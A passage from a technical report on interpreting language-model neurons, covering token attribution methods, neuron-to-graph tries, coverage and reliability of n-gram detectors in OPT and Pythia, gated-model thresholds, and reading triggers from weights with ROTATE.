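| Activation with both | 1 | 1 |
| Activation with only one | 0 | 1 |
| Activation with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Deletion score of each token | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each token | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 |

The Shapley value is a common way to make the scores add up to the activation. A token's Shapley value is the average change it causes when the tokens are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. Here every token gets 0.5, which divides the activation fairly but gives the two cases identical scores, so only the interaction distinguishes them.

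Checking every pair is practical for short texts. A text of ten tokens takes 56 runs of the model: one with the full text, ten with one token replaced, and 45 with two replaced. A text of 1,024 tokens would take about 525,000. Finding patterns that depend on three or more tokens takes even more runs, so it makes sense to shorten the text first.

### Gradients

Deleting tokens one at a time takes one run per token, whereas a gradient gives scores for all tokens in a single backward pass. The gradient of a with respect to a token's embedding measures how a would respond to a tiny change in each coordinate of the embedding. The token's score, known as gradient × input, is the dot product of this gradient and the embedding. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) also uses the chain rule to pass scores from SAE features back to input tokens.

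For the bigram neuron, we can treat each bracket as an input. "Social" then scores 2 and "security" scores 3, which add up with the offset of −4 to the activation of 1. In "social studies", the sum before ReLU is negative, so the gradient is zero and "social" scores 0, even though it supplies half of the 4 needed to reach the threshold. Taking the gradient of the sum before ReLU fixes this for the neuron itself, but not for the earlier neurons that feed into it.

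Researchers who trace circuits, the chains of features through which a model computes something, run the model once on the text and record its attention weights, its normalization factors and which ReLUs are on. They then treat these as constants, which makes the rest of the calculation linear. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the value before a feature's nonlinearity is then exactly the sum of the contributions flowing into it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) traces such contributions back through attention heads to the positions the heads copied from, and eventually to token embeddings. Both papers study features of transcoders, sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP layer, but the calculation works equally well for a neuron.

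The sum is exact only for the recorded run. With the attention weights held fixed, "Paris" and "Lyon" each get a score of 0.5, which is more sensible than the zeros from deletion. But those scores suggest that deleting "Lyon" would halve the activation, when it actually stays at 1. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) says the calculation describes "locally linear propagation".

Fixing the attention weights also hides a token's effect on where a head attends. If the current word causes a head to copy from a name ten tokens back, the name gets credit for the copied information, but the current word gets no credit for directing the head there.

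Attention weights are poor attributions, because a head can give a token a large weight but copy nothing from it that affects the neuron. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) combined the weights across layers and found that the result agreed better with deletion and gradient scores than the raw weights did. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) also compared methods by deleting words. Deletion is a convenient test, but it makes a method that correctly credits redundant tokens look wrong.

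### Neuron to Graph

In *N2G*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) combined shortening, deletion and replacement into an automatic method that turns a neuron's top examples into a set of token patterns. They first tested it on 50 neurons per layer, then applied it in *Neuron to Graph* (2023) to every neuron in a model with six layers of 3,072 neurons each. For each neuron, they started with the 20 top examples from Neuroscope, each 1,024 tokens long.

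The method first truncates the example to the token with the highest activation, called the pivot. Then it puts the preceding tokens back one at a time, from right to left, and stops when the activation on the pivot reaches half its original value. For the bigram neuron, the method might cut "She applied for social security last year" to "security", which has an activation of 0, and then extend it to "social security", which has an activation of 1.

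The next step is saliency, in which the method replaces each remaining token with a special padding token and measures how much of the activation disappears:

importance = 1 − (activation with the token masked) / (original activation)

A token has an importance of 0 if masking it leaves the activation unchanged, and 1 if masking it reduces the activation to zero. (The second paper prints the fraction upside down, but its written explanation matches this version.) In the first paper, Foote and colleagues counted a token as important if masking it removed more than three quarters of the activation, which is an importance above 0.75.

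The twenty examples may include only a few of the words that activate the neuron. To find others, the method masks each important token and uses a small language model, DistilBERT, to predict likely substitutes. It then runs the original model on each new text and keeps those in which the pivot's activation is at least half its original value. Suppose DistilBERT predicts "national" and "food" in place of "social". If "national" contributes 1.7 to the neuron's sum, "national security" gives 1.7 + 3 − 4 = 0.7, and the method keeps it. If "food" contributes nothing, the method drops "food security".

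The method stores the surviving patterns in a trie, a tree in which patterns that start the same way share a branch. This trie runs backwards from the pivot:

```
security
    preceded by "social"      activation 1.0
    preceded by "national"    activation 0.7
```

Unimportant tokens between two important ones become "ignore" nodes, which match any single token. Each branch of the trie ends with the activation for that pattern, divided by the neuron's highest activation in the training data.

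The trie can also predict activations on new text. For each token, the program looks for that token at the top of the trie, then compares the preceding tokens with the branches below. If a complete branch matches, the program returns the stored activation, and otherwise zero. On "a national security adviser", the example trie predicts 0.7 at "security" and zero everywhere else.

Truncation also removes some redundant tokens. If "Lyon" and "Paris" both precede the pivot and "Paris" is closer, truncation works leftwards from the pivot and stops at "Paris". Masking "Paris" now removes the whole activation, so "Paris" gets an importance of 1 instead of 0. The pattern then includes "Lyon" only if another example contains it or DistilBERT suggests it. However, stopping at half the activation also means that the trie leaves out any token responsible only for the other half.

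### How well the graphs predict

Foote and colleagues built each graph from ten of the neuron's 20 top examples and tested it on the other ten. They counted the neuron as firing when its activation exceeded half its maximum. They measured the graph's reliability (precision), which is the share of predicted firings that are real, and its coverage (recall), which is the share of real firings that it predicts.

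They compared the graphs with two simple lookup tables built from the same ten examples. One predicts from the current token alone, and the other requires the current token and the five before it to match exactly. These are averages over all the neurons in a layer:

| Layer | Graph: reliability | Graph: coverage | One token: reliability | One token: coverage | Token and five before: reliability | Token and five before: coverage |
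|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.26 |

In the first layer, the graphs catch nearly as many firings as the single-token table, and their predictions are correct much more often. By the last layer, more than half of the firings they predict are false. The table that requires five earlier tokens is rarely wrong, but it misses most firings because the same six-token sequence seldom occurs twice. Choosing for each example how much context to keep helps, although the graphs still leave out conditions that the neurons depend on.

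Even these figures probably overstate how well the graphs work, because every test text is one of the neuron's strongest examples. Suppose a graph catches every firing but also makes one false prediction per 1,000 tokens. If the neuron fires once in each 1,000-token test text, half of the graph's predictions are correct. In ordinary text where the neuron fires once per 100,000 tokens, the same rate would mean about 100 false predictions for every correct one. The rate may well be lower in unrelated text, but the test doesn't measure this. Foote and colleagues also point out that they left out weaker activations.

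Part of the decline in later layers comes from longer contexts. Foote and colleagues removed context step by step for 100 neurons in each layer and found that neurons in later layers needed more of it on average. One neuron in layer 4 responded to text that began with "category: reptiles" and had the token "idae", as in the family name Gekkonidae, a varying number of tokens back. An ignore node stands for exactly one token, so a branch built with "idae" twelve tokens back will not match a text in which it is thirteen back. The graph drawings leave out the ignore nodes, so a person can see the pattern even where the trie fails to match it.

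Some neurons also can't be described by exact tokens. By searching for graphs in which the same token appears both as context and as pivot, Foote and colleagues found a neuron that seems to fire whenever a sequence repeats, as in "ab...ab", whatever the tokens are. A trie can list only the repeated sequences from the examples it was built from, and can't express "the same token as before". The model was a favourable case because its activation function, SoLU, discourages many neurons in a layer from firing together, which tends to produce neurons with a single meaning.

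The graphs are still useful for finding candidates. Building them for all 18,432 neurons took about 48 hours on one inexpensive GPU, or about nine seconds per neuron. Foote and colleagues could search the graphs for neurons related to import statements in programming languages, which would be difficult with 1,024-token examples full of irrelevant words. Some polysemantic neurons had graphs with separate parts, including one with three parts, for phrases in Dutch, English and Swedish.

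### From neurons to SAE features

The method also works on SAE features with few changes, because they too have one activation per token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applied a simplified version to features of GPT-2 small. This version finds the shortest ending of a text that keeps at least half the feature's activation, then tests which of its tokens can be replaced with padding. It builds each graph from up to 16 randomly chosen texts on which the feature is active, rather than only from the top examples, as Foote and colleagues did. It then measures coverage on another 16 texts.

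Results varied widely from feature to feature. One published graph had a reliability of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.56, while another had 0.06 and 0.05. On average, the patterns fitted best for SAEs that had many features but few active at a time. Coverage was over 1.5 times as high for SAEs that keep only the k most active features at each position as for comparable SAEs that use ReLU, though reliability was slightly lower.

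*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* used such a limited method to save compute. Bills and colleagues had found a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that predicted activation on every "stop" still got a high score. Exposing the error requires checking many places where the explanation predicts activation, which takes a lot of compute if GPT-4 makes the predictions and almost none with a trie. The paper also replaced the features' real activations with the tries' predictions and ran GPT-2 small on the result. The model predicted text better than it would with an account based only on bigrams, but the paper concludes that the method captures only very simple patterns.

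Later work has tried richer patterns. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes features in a structured language that can combine exact wording with broader concepts, so its descriptions aren't limited to exact tokens. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) links tokens that often occur together near a feature's strong activations. The resulting graph looks similar to a neuron graph but contains no attributions, because nobody has tested whether removing a token changes the activation. On a synthetic corpus, token counts sorted features into families more cleanly overall than the graphs did.

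### What the scores depend on

A token's score under any replacement method depends on what replaces it. For the bigram neuron, replacing "social" with a neutral word gives a score of 1. Replacing it with "national" gives 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and the interaction between the two words also falls from 1 to 0.3. Both scores are valid, but the first measures what "social" contributes compared with an irrelevant word, and the second measures what it contributes compared with a near-substitute. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher states the replacement.

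The model may never have seen a padding token in the middle of a sentence, so replacing a word with one could lower the activation because the input is strange, and not because the missing word mattered. Strange input could also raise the activation. Jacovi and colleagues found that word combinations which never occur in real text could push filter activations well beyond their usual range. Plausible substitutes from a language model keep the text natural but tend to resemble the original word, which brings back the problem with "national". Averaging over several kinds of substitutes is a reasonable compromise, and the spread in the results shows how much the choice of substitute matters.

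Deletion also shifts every later token one place to the left. GPT-2 adds a separate learned vector for each absolute position, so all the later inputs change slightly. Models that encode relative distances are affected too, because the tokens on either side of the gap are now closer together. Replacement keeps every position fixed. Truncation moves the pivot close to the start, where models often behave unusually, so a shortened text should keep the opening marker if the original had one. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* tests for this effect by inserting a padding token at the beginning and checking whether the feature's activation changes.

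The surrounding text can also change how words interact. In Tsang and colleagues' example "not very bad", the combined effect of "very" and "bad" depends on "not". They therefore measure each interaction twice, once with the rest of the text in place and once with it replaced by a neutral baseline, and average the squared results. This method can still miss interactions that appear only when some of the other words are present and others are not.

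A pattern found in one text may also fail to activate the neuron in another. Deleting a token shows whether it is necessary in its original context, but testing whether it is sufficient requires inserting it into other text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran the insertion test on SAE features that were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text. For each feature, they ranked tokens, bigrams and trigrams by average activation. They then inserted three top tokens, two bigrams or one trigram into 64-token passages of web text. In some trials, they also inserted the words that usually came before a token.

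Inserting a few words made between 45 and 90 per cent of the features in each setting more active, so those words explained at least part of the features' response. These percentages include features whose average peak activation rose by as little as 0.2 standard deviations. In the 14 settings for Gemma 3 and a DeepSeek model, it rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations for between 23 and 66 of 100 features. Ma and colleagues classified each feature by its strongest result across all the insertion methods, which makes an effect easier to find. A higher average also does not mean that the inserted words activated a feature as strongly as its top examples do.

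## When does a neuron detect an n-gram?

Inserting a word into new text can show that the word raises a neuron's activation. To call the neuron a detector for that word, we also need to know how often it fires when the word occurs and how often it fires when the word is absent. Measuring both requires counts over a whole corpus, because a list of top examples leaves out the places where the word occurs but the neuron doesn't fire.

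### Coverage and reliability

Suppose a token occurs 1,000 times in a corpus. A neuron fires on 960 of these occurrences and 1,200 times in total. Then

reliability = firings on the token / occurrences of the token = 960 / 1,000 = 96%

coverage = firings on the token / all firings of the neuron = 960 / 1,200 = 80%

The token almost always activates the neuron, but the neuron also fires 240 times on other tokens.

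A neuron can have high reliability or high coverage for a token without detecting it. For example, a neuron that fires at every position in the corpus has 100 per cent reliability for every token. If another neuron fires only 50 times, always on "the", it has 100 per cent coverage for "the". But if "the" occurs 50,000 times, the neuron's reliability is only 0.1 per cent, and it probably responds to something in the surrounding text.

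Many neurons respond to several forms of a word. Coverage adds up across tokens, since each position holds only one, while reliability needs a separate check for each token. Here is an invented neuron that fires 610 times:

| Token | Occurrences | Firings | Reliability | Coverage with the tokens above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "river" | 500 | 495 | 99% | 81% |
| "rivers" | 60 | 58 | 97% | 91% |
| "River" | 40 | 40 | 100% | 97% |
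| "stream" | 300 | 15 | 5% | 99.7% |

The first three tokens describe this neuron well. Adding "stream" would raise the coverage slightly, but it would also add 285 false positives, because the neuron fires on only 15 of the token's 300 occurrences.

The tests of neuron graphs predicted a neuron's activations from the text, so reliability was precision and coverage was recall. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, by Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, used neurons to predict tokens and other properties of the text, so there reliability is recall and coverage is precision.

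Coverage is only meaningful when measured on ordinary text, where everything occurs at its natural frequency. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether one neuron detects the titles of scientific papers, using a sample of title tokens and random other tokens. The neuron's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.95. But in the raw counts, paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section titles, which are so rare among random tokens that they barely affected the score.

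### Token detectors in OPT

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, counted triggers in OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron fires whenever its activation is above zero. The texts came to over 5 million tokens and included Wikipedia articles, Reddit posts, mathematics problems and code. A neuron counted as a token detector if it passed three steps:

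1. Five or fewer tokens account for at least 95 per cent of its activations.
2. Collect the tokens on which it fires at least 95 per cent of the time.
3. Together, the collected tokens account for at least 95 per cent of its activations.

The test therefore requires both high coverage and high reliability. (Voita and colleagues call a token "covered" if it passes the second step, which tests what this report calls reliability.) The "river" neuron would pass, but the neuron with 96 per cent reliability and 80 per cent coverage would fail. The counts exclude the marker at the start of each text because many neurons activate mostly on it.

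The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in its 64 layers of 36,864 each. Most of them respond to variants of one word, such as "title", "titles" and "Title". One neuron in layer 10 responds to eight forms of "he", "him" and "himself". It still counts as a token detector because the limit of five applies only to the tokens needed to reach 95 per cent coverage.

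The detectors in different layers mostly respond to different tokens. No layer of the largest model has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers have detectors for over 10,000, about a fifth of the vocabulary. Larger models have more detectors, and in models with at least 13 billion parameters, many of them are already in the first layer.

For over 80 per cent of the detectors, w_out, the vector the neuron writes to the residual stream, points away from the tokens that activate the neuron. If w_out were unrelated to those tokens, we would expect this about half the time. One neuron in layer 5 fires on "weather", raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", and lowers the score of "weather" itself. Voita and colleagues suggest that these neurons help turn a representation of the current token into a prediction of the next one by removing information about the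 current token once it is no longer needed.

Voita and colleagues repeat the counts for bigrams and trigrams in an appendix. As with single tokens, neurons in larger models need fewer n-grams to reach 95 per cent coverage, and each layer responds mostly to new ones. A trigram detector may respond to up to 50 trigrams, whereas the limit for a token detector is five tokens. The number of trigrams with a detector jumps at 30 billion parameters, and the researchers take this as a sign that larger models represent new kinds of features.

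The trigram result is weaker evidence than the token result because the published criteria set no minimum number of occurrences. Suppose a neuron fires at only 40 places in the corpus, and each place ends a trigram that occurs nowhere else. Those 40 trigrams have 100 per cent coverage and each is 100 per cent reliable, so the neuron meets the criteria regardless of what it responds to. Neurons in larger OPT models fire less often, so some of the jump could come from neurons like this.

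The family's 350-million-parameter model showed none of this, and its neurons didn't have small sets of triggers. It applies layer normalization after each attention and MLP layer, while the other models apply it before. The number of detectors can therefore depend on design details that have no obvious connection with n-grams.

### Neurons that no n-gram explains

Many neurons in the lower half of OPT never fired. On a larger corpus of over 20 million tokens, such "dead" neurons made up more than 70 per cent of some layers in the largest model. A reverse activation query for a dead neuron returns arbitrary texts, since the neuron's activation is zero on all of them.

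Some of these neurons may have rare triggers. A neuron that fires on average once per 7 million tokens has about a 6 per cent chance of not firing in 20 million tokens. On a corpus the size of OPT's training data, which had 180 billion tokens, it would fire about 26,000 times, and that could be often enough for the model to learn something useful from it.

Other neurons fire according to a token's position in the text, whatever the token is. To find them, Voita and colleagues computed the mutual information between position and firing:

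I = (1/T) · Σ_p [f_p · log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) · log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f))]

T is the number of positions (2,048 here), f_p is the share of texts in which the neuron fires at position p, and f is the average of f_p over all positions. If the neuron fires equally often at every position, I is 0. If it always fires at half of the positions and never at the others, I is log 2, or about 0.69. Voita and colleagues selected neurons with I above 0.05.

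Ten neurons in the second layer of the smallest OPT model each fire in regular bands of positions. The bands are shifted from one neuron to the next, so together they cover the whole text. An n-gram table for one of these neurons would list thousands of tokens that activate it with moderate reliability and have no common theme. Counting the firings at each position as well as on each token makes the pattern obvious. The larger OPT models don't have these alternating neurons, but some of their neurons fire mainly before or after a certain position.

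### What carries over to gated models

The test for token detectors must be adapted for most current models. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the many open models with SwiGLU neurons, whose activations are rarely exactly zero. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) measured ten gated models and found that 62 to 83 per cent of gates are closed (have a value of zero or below) at a typical token. Even then Swish is not quite zero, so the neuron still has a small activation. If any non-zero activation counts as firing, nearly every neuron fires on every token, and no five tokens could reach 95 per cent coverage.

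We therefore need a threshold, and the result can depend on where we set it. Suppose a neuron has activations between 1 and 4 on all 1,000 occurrences of "river" and about 0.3 on 20,000 other tokens:

| Firing means an activation above | Reliability for "river" | Coverage of "river" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 (reached on 600 of the 1,000) | 60% | 100% |

The same neuron passes the test at one threshold and fails at the other two, so it makes sense to report coverage and reliability for a range of thresholds. Positive and negative activations also need separate counts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives each neuron one description for its positive activations and another for its negative ones. For example, one neuron's positive activations relate to the token "applications", and its negative ones to conjunctions, especially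 "but".

A threshold ignores small activations, although they matter when many neurons have them at once. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that, on average, a gated MLP layer removes between 15 and 46 per cent of a direction added by earlier layers, and that neurons with closed gates do most of the removal. An n-gram count may correctly describe when a single neuron has a large activation and still miss this collective effect.

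No one seems to have published a repeat of the 95 per cent counts on a gated model. ReluLLaMA-7B and ProSparse-7B, two conversions of Llama-2-7B that use ReLU, would be an easy place to start. A closed gate in these models gives an activation of exactly zero, so the original test would apply. But the results might not hold for Llama-2-7B itself, because the conversion largely removes the collective effect of closed gates.

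More evidence on whether gated neurons suppress their triggers comes from *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025), which compares w_in with w_out in 12 gated models. In the early and middle layers, w_out tends to point in the same direction as w_in, so these neurons mostly strengthen what they detect. Neurons that weaken what they detect are common only in later layers. In OPT, by contrast, the suppressing detectors are in the lower half of the network. The two results are not directly comparable, because Voita and colleagues identified neurons by their triggers, whereas Gerstner and Schütze used only the weights. Even so, we shouldn't assume that token detectors in Llama or Qwen remove the current token.

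A study of suppression in a gated model would also need a control. A gated layer on average removes part of its input, so it will often weaken the current token's direction even if none of its neurons target that token. Measuring how much the layer weakens an unrelated token's direction would show whether the effect is specific to the current token.

Some groups of neurons in gated models appear to handle fixed phrases. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) sorts groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B by their effect on the next token. One category covers fixed phrases such as "on behalf of", and another covers groups that promote a single token after any of several related triggers. These categories describe a group's effect on the prediction, so they don't show whether any single neuron fires reliably on a phrase.

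### "Social security" and the sum of three neurons

The strict test leaves out neurons that respond reliably to an n-gram but also to many other things. Gurnee and colleagues studied such neurons in Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They chose 21 compound words whose meaning differs from that of their parts, such as "social security", "prime factors" and "living room". For each compound, they collected 24-token passages from the Pile, a large public text collection:

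- 2,000 passages that end in the compound, such as "social security"
- 4,000 that end in its first word and a different second word, such as "social studies"
- 4,000 that end in a different first word and its second word, such as "national security"

They then searched for neurons whose activation on the last token distinguishes the compound from the other passages. They started at the second layer because Pythia runs attention and MLP layers in parallel, so neurons in the first MLP layer depend only on the current token.

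Many single neurons passed this test almost perfectly. They also did better than random combinations of neurons, which suggests that single neurons are meaningful units here. But when Gurnee and colleagues ran the same neurons on much more text, the neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated n-grams. For example, one neuron that fires on "prime factors" also fires on "International Coven". So these neurons have high reliability but low coverage for their compounds.

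Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all fire on the phrase "social security". Each neuron also fires on unrelated text, sometimes more strongly. But that text is different for each neuron, so the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data.

Adding the neurons' activations can identify a phrase even when unrelated text activates each neuron more strongly. Suppose each of three neurons has an activation of 1 on "social security" and 2 on its other triggers, and no other trigger activates more than one of the three. The sum is 3 for "social security" and at most 2 for anything else, so a threshold of 2.5 separates the phrase from everything else.

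This arrangement can fit very many n-grams into one layer. Suppose each n-gram activates exactly three neurons by one unit each, and no two n-grams share more than one neuron. The sum of an n-gram's three neurons is then 3 when it is present and at most 1 when a different n-gram is present instead. A layer of the smallest Pythia model has 2,048 neurons, which form 2,096,128 pairs. Each n-gram uses three pairs, and no two n-grams can share a pair, so the layer could fit almost 700,000 n-grams. Each neuron would respond to about 1,000 of them, and if they were all equally common, its coverage for any one would be about 0.1 per cent. A real layer is unlikely to be so orderly, but the calculation shows how a layer can detect n-grams reliably even when each neuron, viewed alone, seems to respond to many unrelated ones.

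N-grams suit superposition because two different n-grams of the same length can't end at the same position. Two independent features that each occur with probability p are both present with probability p², and their activations can then add up to look like a third feature. "Social security" and "prime factors" can't cause this error together because they never end at the same position. A threshold is therefore enough to separate the three units that the right n-gram produces from the smaller sum that a wrong one produces.

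Bigrams are also easy to detect. An attention head can copy "social" from the previous position, the current token's embedding supplies "security", and the phrase is either present or absent. A feature for French text may instead depend on many small clues, which together give stronger or weaker evidence. Such a feature is harder to store in superposition because a weak signal for French could be confused with interference from other features.

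A list of top examples can also badly misrepresent a neuron that responds to many n-grams, such as the one that fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Gurnee and colleagues label it 70M.L1.N111, for neuron 111 in layer 1 (counting from zero) of the 70-million-parameter model. On 300 million tokens from the Pile's test set, it responds to many n-grams. On 10 billion tokens from the training set, in 16 of its 20 top examples it fires on the token "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty). Someone who saw only this list would take it for a detector of one German word stem. Searching a larger corpus made the list less informative, because the neuron's strongest trigger filled most of the places. Ranking n-grams by how many of the neuron's firings they account for would bring out the common triggers, even if their activations are lower.

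### What n-gram counts cannot show

An n-gram count can be accurate and still suggest the wrong explanation. The simplest case is a detector for a single token, which appears to respond to every bigram that ends in that token. Suppose "security" occurs 1,000 times, 200 of them after "social", and two neurons fire as follows:

| | After "social" (200) | After other words (800) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 198 | 780 |
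| Neuron B | 198 | 8 |

Both neurons have a reliability of 99 per cent for "social security", but A responds to "security" in general. In a table of single tokens, B looks like a poor detector of "security", with a reliability of about 21 per cent. To distinguish the two cases, one can compare the bigram with bigrams that share only one of its words, as Gurnee and colleagues did. The interaction formula from the previous section makes a similar comparison using activations instead of counts. For a trigram, the comparison must also include the bigram at its end.

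Most n-grams are too rare for us to measure how reliably a neuron fires on them. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion bigrams and 125 trillion trigrams, but a corpus of 5 million tokens contains at most 5 million different trigrams. If a trigram occurs ten times and the neuron fires every time, its measured reliability is 100 per cent. But a neuron with a true reliability of 75 per cent would also fire ten times in a row about 6 per cent of the time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the reliability is above 95 per cent, we would need at least 59 independent occurrences, even if the neuron fired on all of them.

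A minimum count removes the worst cases, but splitting the corpus in half gives a stronger check. We can choose a neuron's triggers on one half and measure their coverage and reliability on the other. The neuron with 40 trigrams that each occur only once would fail, because none of the trigrams chosen on one half would appear in the other. If an n-gram is too rare for this check, we can write new sentences that contain it and run the model on them.

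N-gram tables also miss patterns with gaps. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) studies neurons in GPT-2 Large whose w_out promotes one particular token. One neuron promotes "as", and some attention heads activate it only in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as". A bigram table would list "as early" and "as high" as separate triggers, each with a small count. Counting "as" followed by any one word would combine them, but someone would have to think of that pattern first.

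Long contexts cause a similar problem. Neo and colleagues shortened their prompts much as Foote and colleagues had, but kept at least 80 per cent of the activation rather than half. For a neuron that promotes "go", this reduced a news article about baseball to "while baseball stadiums can come and". If a neuron usually needs more than three tokens, a trigram table cannot describe it properly, however large the corpus.

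The neuron that promotes "go" may also have no consistent trigger in the preceding text, because many different phrases can precede the same word. A second table that counts the token following each firing helps with such neurons. High coverage for "go" in this table, together with a long list of preceding n-grams, would suggest that the neuron responds to the prediction of "go". Neo and colleagues chose neurons that were strongly linked to one output token, so this pattern is probably less common among neurons in general.

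Finally, a word can have high coverage or reliability without causing the neuron to fire. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model that fires on the keyword "return" only in Go code. Its reliability for "return" therefore depends on the corpus. If a tenth of the occurrences come from Go code, the reliability is about 10 per cent, but on Go code alone it would be close to 100 per cent. Measuring reliability separately for each type of text reveals this dependence.

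A neuron that responds to legal contracts will fire reliably on "hereinafter", because the word rarely occurs anywhere else. Counting how often the neuron fires on the word inside and outside contracts helps little, since there may be almost no examples outside them. A better test is to replace "hereinafter" with an ordinary word in a contract, and to insert "hereinafter" into a recipe. A neuron that detects contracts will still fire in the contract but not in the recipe, while a neuron that detects the word will do the opposite.

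## Can a neuron's triggers be found without a corpus?

Corpus search misses any trigger that the corpus does not contain. But the model's weights determine a neuron's activation on every possible input, so researchers have tried to read triggers directly from the weights or to have a program write text that activates the neuron.

### Reading the input weights

The simplest method takes the dot product of the neuron's input vector w with the embedding e_v of every token v in the vocabulary and ranks the tokens by w·e_v. This is the first term of the expression Elhage and colleagues derived for a one-layer model. The method gives a ranking even for a neuron that never fired in the corpus, and it takes little compute. OLMo-7B's residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, so ranking 50,000 tokens for both input vectors of all 352,256 neurons takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ multiplications. Running the model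 takes roughly 7 billion multiplications per token of text, so the whole ranking takes about as much compute as processing 20,000 tokens, a thousandth of the corpus used for GLUScope.

The method works best on the first layer. Pythia's first MLP layer depends only on the current token, so the ranking for that layer is exact if we normalize each embedding as the model does.

In most models, an attention layer comes before the first MLP layer, so earlier tokens also affect the neuron. We can make another list for each attention head h, ranking tokens by w·W_h·e_v, which measures how much a token would add to the neuron's input if the head attended to it. For a neuron that detects "social security", "security" should rank high on the first list, and "social" should rank high on the list for a head that copies from the previous position. The lists don't show where each head will attend in a given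 text.

Deeper in the network, the residual stream contains everything earlier layers have added. Suppose layer 8 writes a direction whenever the text is a legal contract, and a neuron in layer 20 reads that direction. No single token's embedding has to point that way, so the top-ranked tokens may overlap with it only by accident. Earlier layers can also remove the current token's direction, as many token detectors in OPT appear to do, so a neuron may not respond to its top-ranked token.

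In the later layers, the stream comes to resemble the model's prediction of the next token. Researchers therefore multiply w by the unembedding instead of the embedding, and the high-ranking tokens are those that activate the neuron when the model is about to predict them. Gerstner and Schütze used this method to tell from the weights that neuron 31.9634 had something to do with "again". Some models, including Gemma 2, use the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding, so both methods give the same list, and you can't tell from it whether a neuron responds to "again" in the text or to "again" as a likely next word.

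### Splitting a neuron with ROTATE

A single ranking also works badly for polysemantic neurons, because tokens from several unrelated triggers share the top places. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduced ROTATE to separate these triggers. It searches for directions, called vocabulary channels, that stay close to w and strongly favour a small set of tokens.

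To find such directions, ROTATE needs a measure of how concentrated a ranking is. For a direction v, let z_i be the dot product of v with the unembedding vector of token i. The measure is the kurtosis of these scores:

Kurt(z) = average of ((z_i − μ) / σ)⁴ − 3

where μ is the mean of the scores and σ their standard deviation. The fourth power gives great weight to a few extreme scores. Scores that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of 0. If ten tokens out of 10,000 score 1 and the rest score 0, the kurtosis is about 995, and if half of them score 1, it is −2.

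Avrahamy and colleagues checked that high kurtosis goes with a single meaning. Earlier research had identified neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B whose w_out promotes one clear concept. The median such neuron had higher kurtosis than 90 per cent of random neurons from the same layers in Llama and 95 per cent in OLMo.

ROTATE then looks for the v that minimizes

loss = −λ·log(1 + Kurt(z)) + 1 − cos(w, v)

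The first term rewards high kurtosis. The rest is a penalty that grows as v turns away from w, without which the search could end at the same few directions for every neuron. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. The program doesn't change v freely but computes it from another vector h, which it adjusts by gradient descent:

v = w − 2·(w·h / h·h)·h

This reflects w in a mirror at right angles to h, so v always has the same length as w. The operation is not a rotation, despite the method's name. A single reflection can already turn w into any other vector of the same length, which explains why Avrahamy and colleagues found almost no difference when they combined two reflections to get a true rotation.

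Repeating the search from a new random h tends to lead back to the same channel. After each search, ROTATE therefore ignores the tokens whose scores lie more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean, so the next search has to find a direction that favours other tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues ran 50 searches for each weight vector. They also excluded "glitch tokens", which the model hardly saw in training and whose extreme vectors can produce high kurtosis for almost any neuron.

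In neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, one channel of w_gate favours "until" and another favours "negative". The neuron's activation is −4.53 on the phrase "it wasn't until 1817" and +2.76 on a line of code that compares numbers. The first activation is negative because a w_in channel for "until" points against the residual stream in such sentences, which makes the input value negative while the gate value is positive.

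Avrahamy and colleagues also found that about 97 per cent of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 in the ordinary ranking by w, with a median rank of 122,302 out of 256,000. They take this as a sign that channels reveal tokens which the plain ranking misses, but tokens picked at random would have a similar median rank, about 128,000. A mixture of tokens from the top and bottom of the ranking would also have a median near the middle, so the median doesn't show that the channels are spurious, but we do need to test them against the neuron's real activations.

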